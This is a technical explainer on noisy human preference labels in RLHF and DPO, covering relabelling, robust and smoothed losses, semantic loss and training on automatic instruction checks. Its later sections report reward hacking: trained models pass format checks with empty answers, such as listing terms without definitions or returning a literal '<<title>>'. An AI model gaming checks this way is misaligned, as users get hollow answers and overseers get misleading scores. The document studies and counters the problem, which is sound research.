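Researchers were reversing labels before they had such a verified set. Wang and colleagues, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. For each pair, they averaged how far the ten models scored the preferred response above the rejected one. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher.

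To test this signal, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages. GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 16.4% of the time. Training on the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs made a reward model worse, while reversing their labels improved it. This suggests that many of the flagged labels were probably wrong, at least by the standard of these tests.

But all ten models were trained on the same dataset, so they may repeat its raters' mistakes, and their disagreement with a label shows only that the label is unusual. If most raters preferred confident prose, the models would probably flag the label of a careful rater who chose the short, correct Titanic answer, and the developer would reverse it. Looking up the year would confirm the rater's choice.

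GPT-4 had learned from more than these labels, but it may favour fluent prose as the raters did, so it isn't an independent check either. A model can judge every pair, including those that differ only in tone, while a date lookup covers far fewer. But the lookup's errors have different causes from the raters'.

A second opinion is more useful if it comes from a model trained on better labels. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 37,618 human-labelled comparisons of Chinese responses and used it to drop inconsistent labels from 332,370 comparisons by GPT-4o. Their benchmark score combines the share of pairs judged correctly with the share of prompts for which every comparison is correct. Filtering raised the score of a reward model trained on the GPT-4o labels from 0.549 to 0.632, most of the way to the 0.647 scored by a model trained only on the much smaller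 human set. Training on both sets, after also balancing the lengths of the GPT-4o responses, raised the score only slightly further, to 0.657.

### Keeping, dropping or reversing a label

Suppose a check covers 400 pairs, the raters are right on 70% of them, and the raters and the check err independently. The table compares the three treatments for a good check and a mediocre one.

| Treatment of contradicted labels | Check right 95% of the time | Check right 75% of the time |
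|---|---|---|
| Keep | 400 pairs, 70% correct | 400 pairs, 70% correct |
| Drop | 272 pairs, 98% correct | 240 pairs, 88% correct |
| Reverse | 400 pairs, 95% correct | 400 pairs, 75% correct |

If a developer reverses every label that the check contradicts, the labels on these pairs all match the check's results. They are then as accurate as the check, and the raters have no influence on them. Dropping the contradicted pairs instead leaves only those on which the raters and the check agree, so the remaining labels are more accurate.

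With the good check, dropping discards 128 pairs, 114 of which would have been correct after reversal, so reversing is worth doing. With the mediocre check, dropping discards 160 pairs, only 90 of which would have been correct after reversal, so reversing is barely better than guessing. Dropping is also safer when a check repeats the same mistake, for example because it relies on an outdated table.

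Repairing suspicious human labels and filtering them out worked about equally well in one direct test. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) flagged suspicious labels in HH-RLHF and retrained a model with DPO after either repairing or filtering them. Both treatments raised accuracy by about 0.5 to 0.6 points across all test pairs, and by 3.1 to 3.5 points on the test pairs whose own wrong labels the researchers had corrected.

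Some contradictions don't point to an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in two datasets where the same person had rated similar prompts. Typical raters, not just a few careless ones, often gave similar prompts substantially different scores. If a rater might have chosen differently on another day, reversing the label replaces one unstable judgment with its opposite. Dropping the label or giving it less weight is more appropriate.

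### How many labels are wrong?

Recent audits report very different numbers of errors, mainly because they look for them in different ways. Song and colleagues, at Google, gave a language model the two responses in a pair and measured the probability it assigned to the human's choice. They then repeated this after showing the model a labelled example with a similar prompt. They flagged the pair and asked another model to judge it if such examples raised or lowered the probability by an unusually large amount.

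This process confirmed 191 wrong labels among the 8,552 pairs in HH-RLHF's test set, or 2.2%. At least two of three AI judges agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38. Wang and colleagues' 25% is the share of labels that ten models disagreed with, whereas Song and colleagues counted only errors that their filter flagged and a judge confirmed. The true share of wrong labels could be well above 2.2%, since the judges never saw most of the pairs.

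Song and colleagues also audited HelpSteer2, in which people rated single responses. They looked for top-rated responses that shared a flaw with a similar, low-rated response. An AI judge confirmed 18 of 70 flagged cases, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control group. The errors included invented citations, wrong calendar dates and ignored formatting instructions, which a lookup or a program could catch.

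Land and Bikel had 114 models answer about 21,000 benchmark questions, most of which involve choosing the best of several responses. They flagged 874 labels as suspicious because stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the recorded answer. GPT-5.4, which combined the opinions of several strong models, judged 81% of these to be wrong or a matter of taste. Among the 200 most suspicious labels, excluding matters of taste, 95% were wrong.

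Many of these errors came from automatic rules. Some benchmarks had used format checks to decide which response was better, so a response could win by meeting a formatting requirement even though it missed the point of the request. Relabelling preference pairs with a program can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Other errors came from older datasets that benchmark developers had reused without checking.

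An audit can also mark a correct label as wrong if it tests for something the raters weren't asked to judge. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that 82.2% of preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, were unsafe according to GPT-4o mini. But the label in that dataset marks the safer of two responses, and both can be unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of rejected responses were safe, because raters often rejected a response for being unhelpful. Many of these labels correctly answer the question the raters received, even if they are poor data for teaching a model to refuse.

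### Which pairs the corrections favour

Relabelling also changes what a model learns from a dataset, because a check can correct only the pairs it covers. Suppose the 400 pairs in the earlier example belong to a set of 1,000, and the other 600 differ in ways that no program can test, such as tone. The raters are right on 70% of the pairs in each group. Reversing labels with the good check raises accuracy to 95% on the checkable pairs and leaves it at 70% on the rest. The checkable pairs' share of all correct labels rises from 40% to 48%, so the model gets a clearer signal about facts than about tone.

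Dropping contradicted pairs, rather than reversing them, shrinks the checkable pairs from 40% to 31% of the data. In most of the dropped pairs, a rater chose the wrong answer. If reversed, these pairs could have taught the model that a confident paragraph can be worse than a short correct answer. If the developer keeps only pairs that a check has confirmed, the data loses all the judgments about tone.

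From the start, the Skywork annotators favoured checkable pairs, prioritising objective choices with little controversy and discarding pairs when they could not decide which response was better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used a much stricter safety filter, which kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs and unintentionally raised PKU-SafeRLHF's share of the data from 47% to 64%.

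Two labelling methods applied to the same responses can select different prompts for training. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a rule-based labeller found a clear preference on 799 prompts and an AI judge found one on 815, but only 621 prompts were in both sets. A developer who compares models trained on the two sets is therefore comparing different prompts as well as different labels.

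Song and colleagues reduce one form of this problem by never deleting pairs with rare prompts, even when the labels look wrong, though they can still reverse those labels. This keeps unusual topics in the data, but it doesn't make judgments about tone easier to verify.

Developers can test a model separately on facts and on other preferences to check whether better factual labels make it worse at predicting those preferences. In the Skywork results, adding the reversed pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.4% to 87.2% on a benchmark with verifiable answers, and from 77.3% to 79.8% on votes from Chatbot Arena, which record what people prefer.

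## Changing the preference loss instead of the labels

To relabel preference pairs, developers have to find the wrong labels. If they only have an estimate of how many are wrong, they can leave the data unchanged and alter the training loss. The simplest altered losses assume that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. A constraint check can improve on this by giving each pair its own ε.

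### Two losses for random errors

Suppose a rater's label is "A is better" and the model in training gives this label a probability p. The standard DPO loss is −log p, and the loss on the reversed label would be −log(1 − p). The smoothed loss mixes the two:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss on the given label + ε × loss on the reversed label.

If ε = 0.2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, so training doesn't push the model to be more confident than that. Eric Mitchell proposed this loss for DPO in 2023 and called it conservative DPO.

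Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that the smoothed loss is biased. If A is better in many similar pairs but 20% of the labels are wrong, a model trained with ordinary DPO settles at p = 0.8, the share of labels that favour A. Smoothing dilutes these labels a second time. The total weight on A falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the model settles there, even further from the truth.

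Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the given label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε).

For ε = 0.2, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. Let a be the ordinary loss on "A is better" and b the loss on "B is better". If A is better, the rater gives the right label 80% of the time, for a loss of 1.33a − 0.33b, and the wrong one 20% of the time, for a loss of 1.33b − 0.33a. The b terms cancel in the average, leaving exactly a, the DPO loss on the true label.

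The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the score difference when A is better and the model already gives A a 73% chance.

| Loss, with ε = 0.2 | Push towards A from a correct label | Push towards B from a wrong label | Average push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Smoothed | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Robust | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

On average, robust DPO updates the model as strongly as ordinary DPO would with perfect labels. But it doesn't identify the wrong labels, and each one does more harm than it would under DPO. The method relies on correct labels for similar pairs to outweigh the wrong ones. If a pair is unlike any other in the data, robust DPO just gives its label more weight than DPO does.

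### What robust DPO guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained model and the best possible one is at most proportional to

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of labels and d is the number of parameters. The proof covers log-linear models, which roughly means training only the last layer of a language model. It also requires the starting model to produce sufficiently varied responses. Under these conditions, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with perfect ones. That is 2.8 times as many if 20% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are.

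The researchers tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and they reversed 40% of the labels at random. They applied the same corrections to DPO and to a reward model used for reinforcement learning. The table gives the average sentiment score of the resulting reviews.

| Training method | Correct labels | 40% reversed, no correction | Smoothed loss | Robust loss |
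|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Smoothing made DPO worse but improved the reward model. The robust loss did best in both cases, in a test that matched its assumptions exactly, since the errors were random and the researchers knew how common they were.

They did not know the error rate in Anthropic's dialogue data, so they tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for the smoothed loss. They chose ε by robust DPO's accuracy on held-out labels and used the same value for the smoothed loss, which may have disadvantaged it.

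A more serious weakness of choosing ε this way is that the held-out labels contain the same consistent errors as the training labels, so a developer can easily underestimate how many labels are wrong. The way Ganchev and colleagues chose their bound for copied links has the same weakness.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Random errors make a preference look weaker, but the better response still gets more votes as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Systematic errors can reverse the preference. Suppose raters are right on 90% of all pairs, but on only 40% of pairs where the wrong answer is a confident paragraph. On those pairs, DPO learns a 40% probability that the correct answer is preferred. Robust DPO with ε = 0.1, the overall error rate, lowers this to (0.4 − 0.1)/0.8 = 37.5%, because its correction for random errors shifts the probability further toward the majority label.

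*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each pair its own weight and tests this in simulations where the chance of an error depends on the responses' features. With skewed features, the errors pulled DPO towards the wrong preferences. The weighted method had the smallest error in direction of the methods compared, but even with settings tuned on clean data, it was only slightly better than DPO (0.566 against 0.591). *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also replaces the single ε with a probability of error for each pair. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a function that sets each pair's weight.

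A single ε is also hard to estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values between 0.05 and 0.2 as covering most real datasets. But Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic tool, Cleanlab, on five datasets and got estimates from 1.4% to 47.8%. The estimate for HH-RLHF was 39.0%, although Song and colleagues' audit had confirmed errors in only 2.2% of its test pairs. Robust DPO hardly differs from DPO when ε = 0.022, since its weights are 1.02 and −0.02, but the weights grow to about 2.8 and −1.8 when ε = 0.39.

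Part of this gap probably comes from how the tool counted items. It examined 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, twice the number of training pairs, so it evidently treated each response as a separate item. A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled.

### Leaving out labels that don't fit

Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, uses the estimated error rate to decide how many labels to leave out of training. It is based on optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest match between two collections. Here, one collection contains the labelled responses and the other contains the reward model's predictions. Training repeats these steps:

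1. Represent each prompt and response as an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.
2. Predict a score for each response with the current reward model.
3. Calculate the cost of matching each label to each prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two embeddings plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
4. Find the cheapest match that covers only a share κ of the labels. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the estimated error rate.
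5. Update the reward model using only the matched labels.

If a response is labeled "bad" but the model gives high scores to it and to similar responses, every nearby match carries a large penalty, so the method will probably leave the label out. It drops suspicious labels but does not reverse them.

Pan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward model's error, measured against the true labels. The bound covers only the responses the method keeps and includes a term for wrong labels that remain among them. It does not guarantee that the method drops the right responses.

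The experiments used datasets with scores for single responses, converted the scores to "good" or "bad", reversed about 20% of the training labels, and trained a small network on the embeddings. They did not include smoothed or robust DPO, but some of the baselines are closely related. F-correction adjusts the model's predictions for the estimated error rates before comparing them with the labels, and NLS gives the opposite of each given label a negative weight, as robust DPO does. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the unaltered test labels that each method explained. ILDE was the strongest of the 15 competing methods.

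| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| F-correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| NLS | 0.195 | 0.441 | 0.703 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Most of the gain came from leaving labels out. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a version that left labels out but didn't compare embeddings reached 0.751, while a version that compared embeddings but kept every label reached 0.710.

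Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models, then tested these with prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of safe responses on HarmBench rose from 72.7% with the uncorrected reward model to 74.5% with SelectiveRM. On a second benchmark, FFT, it rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

The method assumes that correct labels are more consistent with the labels of similar responses than wrong labels are. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors could break this assumption. If most raters share a mistake, the careful rater's label is the one that doesn't fit, and the same problem arises with Wang and colleagues' ten reward models. The embeddings are unlikely to help, because two Titanic answers that differ by one digit will have very similar embeddings.

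### An error rate for each pair

A check provides evidence from outside the labels, which developers can use to set ε separately for each pair. None of the experiments above tests this, so what follows is a derivation from the formulas.

In the earlier example, the rater is right 70% of the time and an independent check is right 95% of the time. The rater's label is wrong 2% of the time when the two agree and 89% of the time when they disagree. A single ε of 0.3, the rater's overall error rate, would be right for pairs the check does not cover but far off for every pair it does.

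Putting each pair's own ε into the smoothed loss gives

−(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p).

This is the loss for training on a soft label that gives the rater's choice a probability of 1 − ε. Posterior regularization (PR) also trains on a soft label in its fitting step, after combining the rater's label and the check into a posterior. When the check contradicts a label, the given label gets a weight of 0.11 and the reversed label 0.89, so training mostly follows the reversed label. Over many similar pairs in which A is better, the model would converge to a 91% probability for A, compared with 58% if every pair had an ε of 0.3.

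The robust loss can use the same error rates. For a label that the check contradicts, with ε = 0.89, the weights become −0.14 for the given label and 1.14 for the reversed one, so the formula reverses the label by itself. On average, the robust loss still equals the loss on the true label if ε depends only on whether the rater and the check agree.

The difficulty arises when ε is near 0.5, because the formula then divides by almost zero. A mediocre check is likely to put ε in this range. The table shows the weights on contradicted labels for a check that is right 75% of the time, under two estimates of the rater's accuracy.

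| Estimated rater accuracy | ε | Smoothed loss: given, reversed | Robust loss: given, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.44, 0.56 | −3.5, 4.5 |
| 76% | 0.49 | 0.51, 0.49 | 19, −18 |

Raising the estimate by six points barely changes the smoothed loss, but it shifts the robust loss from moderately against the rater's label to overwhelmingly in favour of it. Under the robust loss, the pairs with the least evidence about which response is better would dominate training.

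Developers can avoid this by reversing any label that is probably wrong (ε above 0.5), replacing its ε with 1 − ε, and leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε. When all pairs share one ε, the division only rescales the total loss and doesn't change which model has the lowest loss. When ε varies, leaving it out makes each pair count in proportion to 1 − 2ε, so pairs with more uncertain labels count less. For example, a label with ε = 0.49 gets weights of 0.51 and −0.49, and over many such pairs the effects of right and wrong labels nearly cancel.

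### Turning a logical rule into a loss

Semantic loss is a more general way to put a declarative constraint into a loss. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined it as

−log(probability that the constraint holds),

treating the model's outputs as independent chances that each statement is true.

If a model accepts response A with probability 0.6 and response B with probability 0.5, the probability that it accepts both is 0.30, only A 0.30, only B 0.20, and neither 0.20. The constraint that the model accepts exactly one response holds with probability 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so the semantic loss is 0.69. The constraint "if the model accepts B, it also accepts A" fails only when the model accepts B alone, so it holds with probability 0.80 and the loss is 0.22.

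PR only requires a constraint to hold on average, whereas semantic loss uses the probability that it holds in each case. For a strict constraint, semantic loss is the same term that Liang and colleagues' measurement model adds to the log-likelihood.

Xu and colleagues added the semantic loss, multiplied by a weight, to an ordinary training loss. For recognizing handwritten digits, their constraint was that each image shows exactly one digit. With 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, this raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image was labelled, accuracy barely changed, from 99.34% to 99.36%.

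### DPO as a logical formula

Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, worked in the other direction. They started from existing preference losses and derived the formulas behind them. Let M(A) mean that the model in training accepts A as a valid response, with the model's probability of writing A as its chance of being true. Ref(A) means the same for the reference model. If A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, the formula for DPO is

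(Ref(A) ∧ M(B)) → (Ref(B) ∧ M(A)),

where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". It is equivalent to two rules:

- If the reference model accepts A and the trained model accepts B, the trained model must also accept A.
- If the reference model accepts A but not B, the trained model must not accept B.

The formula alone does not produce the DPO loss. DPO compares the total probability of the cases that satisfy the right-hand side with the total for the left-hand side. Cases that satisfy both count on both sides, and cases that satisfy neither drop out. The log of this ratio is

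log[ π_ref(B|x) π(A|x) / (π_ref(A|x) π(B|x)) ],

which is exactly the score difference in DPO before multiplying by β. Richardson and colleagues note that these extra conditions on which cases count are hard to justify from first principles.

Changing the conditions creates a new loss. This is easiest to see if we remove the reference model from DPO, which leaves an existing loss called CPO. The table uses the probabilities from the two-statement example. ORPO is also an existing loss, while cCPO and unCPO are new ones that Richardson and colleagues derived.

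| Model accepts | Probability | CPO | ORPO | cCPO | unCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.30 | Counts for and against | Ignored | For | For |
| Only A | 0.30 | For | For | For | For |
| Only B | 0.20 | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Neither | 0.20 | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | For |
| Total for and against | | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Loss with β = 1 | | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

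All four losses share the rule "if the model accepts B, it also accepts A". unCPO adds no conditions to this rule, so it equals the ordinary semantic loss. DPO involves four predictions, two from each model, and Richardson and colleagues calculate that at most about 4.3 billion losses can be defined on them.

They tested four new losses that don't use a reference model on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback. A separate reward model compared each model's responses with those of a model trained with CPO. cCPO won 52.0% of comparisons, and the other three won 46.0% to 48.9%. These figures count ties as wins for the new loss, so cCPO may be no better than CPO.

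The results also varied by task. A model trained with one new loss won 57.9% of comparisons on prompts from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, but only 34.7% on questions with false premises. With unCPO, the model satisfied the rule without learning what the designer intended. Accepting neither response also satisfies the rule, so training drove the probabilities of both towards zero.

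### Adding an outside fact to the formula

Richardson and colleagues' formulas describe only relations between the two models' predictions and contain no statement such as "response B gives the right date". Two pairs with the same probabilities get the same loss, even if a check confirms one label and contradicts the other.

Semantic loss could include such a fact, although the experiments above do not test this. Suppose the rater's label is "A is better". Let the first statement be "A is better", with the model's probability p, and the second be "this label is wrong", with a probability ε based on the check. Exactly one of them must be true, so the semantic loss is

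−log[ p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε ].

This loss has the same form as F-correction, but with a separate error rate for each pair. If the model gives A a 73% chance and the check supports the label (ε = 0.02), the loss pushes towards A with a strength of 0.26. If the check contradicts the label (ε = 0.89), it pushes towards B with a strength of 0.48. At ε = 0.5 the push is zero, so this loss avoids the robust loss's instability.

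Each push matches that of a soft label that combines the rater, the check and the model's own prediction, as in Logic-LNCL. Using the model's prediction removes the bias of the smoothed loss when the error rates are right, but it makes a confident mistake hard to correct. Suppose the model gives the wrong response a 99% chance, and a label with an ε of 0.2 favours the right one. Ordinary DPO would push towards the right response with a strength of 0.99, but this loss would do so with a strength of only 0.03. Correcting this mistake would require a check accurate enough to bring ε close to zero, or applying the check before the model became so confident.

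## Training on automatic instruction checks

For some instructions, developers don't need a preference label. If a user asks for at most 100 words, a program can count the words in any response, and the result can serve directly as the reward. The check then largely replaces the rater, and the reward doesn't reflect what a rater would prefer in the rest of the answer.

### Constraints that a program can verify

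Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on automatic instruction checks in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Each prompt combines a task, such as writing a recipe, with one or more constraints on the output, such as a word count or a required keyword. A short Python function tests each constraint.

The usual benchmark for this skill, IFEval, has only 25 types of constraint, and some models with just 2 billion parameters score above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned these 25 types rather than the general skill, so they built IFBench (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that Peng and colleagues used), which attaches 58 new types to 300 unpublished prompts from real users. One new type requires a response to have two statements for every question, and another requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. GPT-4.1 and Claude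 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

For training, they wrote 29 more types, which don't overlap with IFBench, and added the 25 from IFEval. The training works as follows:

1. Take a prompt from a public dataset and attach up to six constraints, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictory ones.
2. Have the model write a group of responses, usually 16.
3. Run the check for each constraint and add up the results. Each result can have its own weight.
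4. Compare each response's reward with the group's average, and make the above-average responses more likely. This algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

They applied this to an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. On IFBench's constraints about individual words, such as using only words of prime length, its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Training with several constraints per prompt worked better than training with one, even though IFBench prompts have at most two.

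Automatic checks can also label preference pairs for DPO, as a rater would. Pyatkin and colleagues tried this with 31,751 prompts, pairing a response that met every constraint with a response that broke at least one. Starting from the same Tülu model, they trained with DPO on these pairs and with GRPO on the same prompts. DPO scored 79.7 on IFEval, slightly below the starting score, while GRPO scored 89.7. On IFBench the scores were close, at 29.3 for DPO and 30.6 for GRPO.

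Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, also found that DPO on pairs labelled by automatic checks did not improve IFEval scores. Each pair needs one response that passes the checks and one that fails, and they got both for only 20% of their instructions, even with 64 attempts at each.

### What happened to the rest of the answer

The Tülu model's general answers got worse after the training, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered each prompt with its constraints removed, and the model's ratings were lower after the training.

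In the most extreme example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never addressed the pricing question.

To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences. If V is the reward from the checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

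- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7,
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7,
- V if V ≤ 0.

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. Unlike the summed rewards described earlier, this rule depends only on whether the score clears the threshold, so a very high score adds no extra reward.

The rule still lets preference outweigh a constraint. Suppose a prompt has three constraints worth 1 point each. A well-rated response that meets two of them earns 3 points, while a poorly rated response that meets all three earns 2.5. A response that meets none earns 0 points, even if it is well rated.

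| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Adding the reward model prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval but also eliminated about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. The comparison is inexact because the combined run used groups of 8 responses instead of 16.

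### Measuring the answer and the constraint separately

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, used two measures to examine whether current models have the same problem. Constraint satisfaction is the share of IFBench prompts on which a model's response passes every check. Response quality is a rating from 1 to 10 of how well the response answers the request with the constraint removed. For frontier models, they averaged the ratings of three AI judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

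Frontier models that satisfied constraints more often tended to give worse responses. All of the models tested answered well when they saw only the request. Adding the constraint lowered the quality of their responses, and the drop was largest for the models that satisfied constraints most often. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for its explanation when given only the request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00 even though IFBench counts it as a full success.

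Some instructions unavoidably lower quality. Nobody can write a good summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, for example. But a response that must include five numbers can still include a full explanation.

Results from the publicly released OLMo 3 models suggest that training contributes to the problem. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version trained with verifiable rewards satisfied more constraints than the DPO version but gave worse answers. OLMo's training also covered other tasks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction checks. Yoon and colleagues isolated that effect by training five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on the checks alone. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0 to 44.9, and average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

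### CALIF and its likelihood region

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. For a request x, constraints c and a response y, Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The last term is the same for every response. The first term on the right measures whether the response meets the constraints, which is what the checks reward. The second measures how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone, and training on checks leaves it out.

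The frozen model from before the training can supply the second term. It calculates the average log probability of the response's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, given only the request. Simply adding this likelihood to the reward doesn't work, however, because a model can raise it by repeating predictable phrases. CALIF, Yoon and colleagues' method, instead sets a likelihood region for each prompt:

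1. Before training, the frozen model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone.
2. It scores both responses given the request alone. The first score is the lower bound and the second is the upper bound.
3. During training, a response below the region keeps its reward from the checks. A response inside the region gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. A response above the region gets a total reward of zero.

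If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, no response gets a bonus, and the reward is still zero above the upper bound.

One prompt asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. A model trained on checks alone wrote two sentences, one of which was "Every sentence ends with an emoji." The response's average log probability was −5.05, or about 0.6% per token. A model trained with CALIF wrote a full explanation with an average of −0.84, or 43% per token. If the region ran from −1.4 to −0.7 and both responses passed the check, the short one would earn 1.0 and the full one 1.1. A repetitive response with an average of −0.3 would earn nothing.

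Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so even a reward difference of 0.1 can have a large effect. If all eight responses in a group pass the checks and four get the bonus, those four score about one standard deviation above the average and the other four about one below. Once a model reliably passes the checks, the bonus therefore determines what it learns next. This may be why bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

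Across the five configurations, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 27.0 to 34.6, less than half the gain from training on checks alone. Average quality was 4.59, slightly above the starting level. CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other instruction-following benchmarks, while training on checks alone did so in 14.

The table shows what each part contributed for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

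| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks plus likelihood, no region | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

The model wrote very short answers without the lower bound and long, repetitive ones without the upper bound. A stronger KL penalty could not replace the bounds, because constraint satisfaction was only 23.0 when Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to restore the original quality.

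They also compared CALIF with a bonus for responses that an AI judge rated above average. The bonus usually led to higher quality ratings, as expected, because the same prompt produced both the reward and the rating. CALIF did better on most of the 11 measures overall and needed no judge during training. But likelihood doesn't measure truth, so a fluent paragraph with the wrong year for the Titanic could easily fall inside the region.

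### A correct check and a wrong override

Another IFBench prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads as a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B described each term in a sentence but left out the markers, so it failed the check. After training on checks alone, it listed the four names with "!?!?" before each and passed, but gave no definitions.

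The AI judge rated the first answer 5 out of 10 and the second 1. A rater asked to choose the more helpful answer would very probably agree, but the check would rank the two answers the other way. The check is right about both responses, but it doesn't measure what the rater values, so overriding the label would teach a model that repeating the question in the right format is better than answering it.

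The CALIF model put the markers in front of real definitions and scored 6. If a pair contained that answer and the bare list, both would pass the instruction check, so the rater's label would stay unchanged.

Guo and colleagues measured how often models exploit checks in this way. They wrote trap instructions that invite a shortcut, such as asking for a blog title in double angle brackets "like <<title>>". A model that returns exactly "<<title>>" passes a check for the brackets without writing a title. A 7-billion-parameter model they trained on scripts alone took such shortcuts on up to 65.7% of the traps. The traps did not affect the reward, so the model had no incentive to avoid them.

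Guo and colleagues add a second check, in which a language model infers what the user wants and judges whether the response provides it. A response earns a reward only if it passes both checks. They report that this reduced the rate of shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. Without the second check, a model could score 90.0% on IFEval and still have a high rate of shortcuts, so the benchmark score alone would not have revealed them.

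### How often checks are wrong

Checks can also misjudge the property they test. Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026), in *CAPITU*, audited the checks in a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark. An annotator judged 100 responses without seeing the checks' results. The annotator found that all 53 responses that had passed followed the instruction, but so did 8 of the 47 that had failed. In five of those eight, the check required a minimum number of bullet points that the prompt never mentioned. In two others, it counted "nos", a contraction meaning "in the", as a first-person pronoun.

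*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Of 19 audited checks, 18 matched the human labels exactly, one of them only after a bug fix. The remaining check, which required at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 responses.

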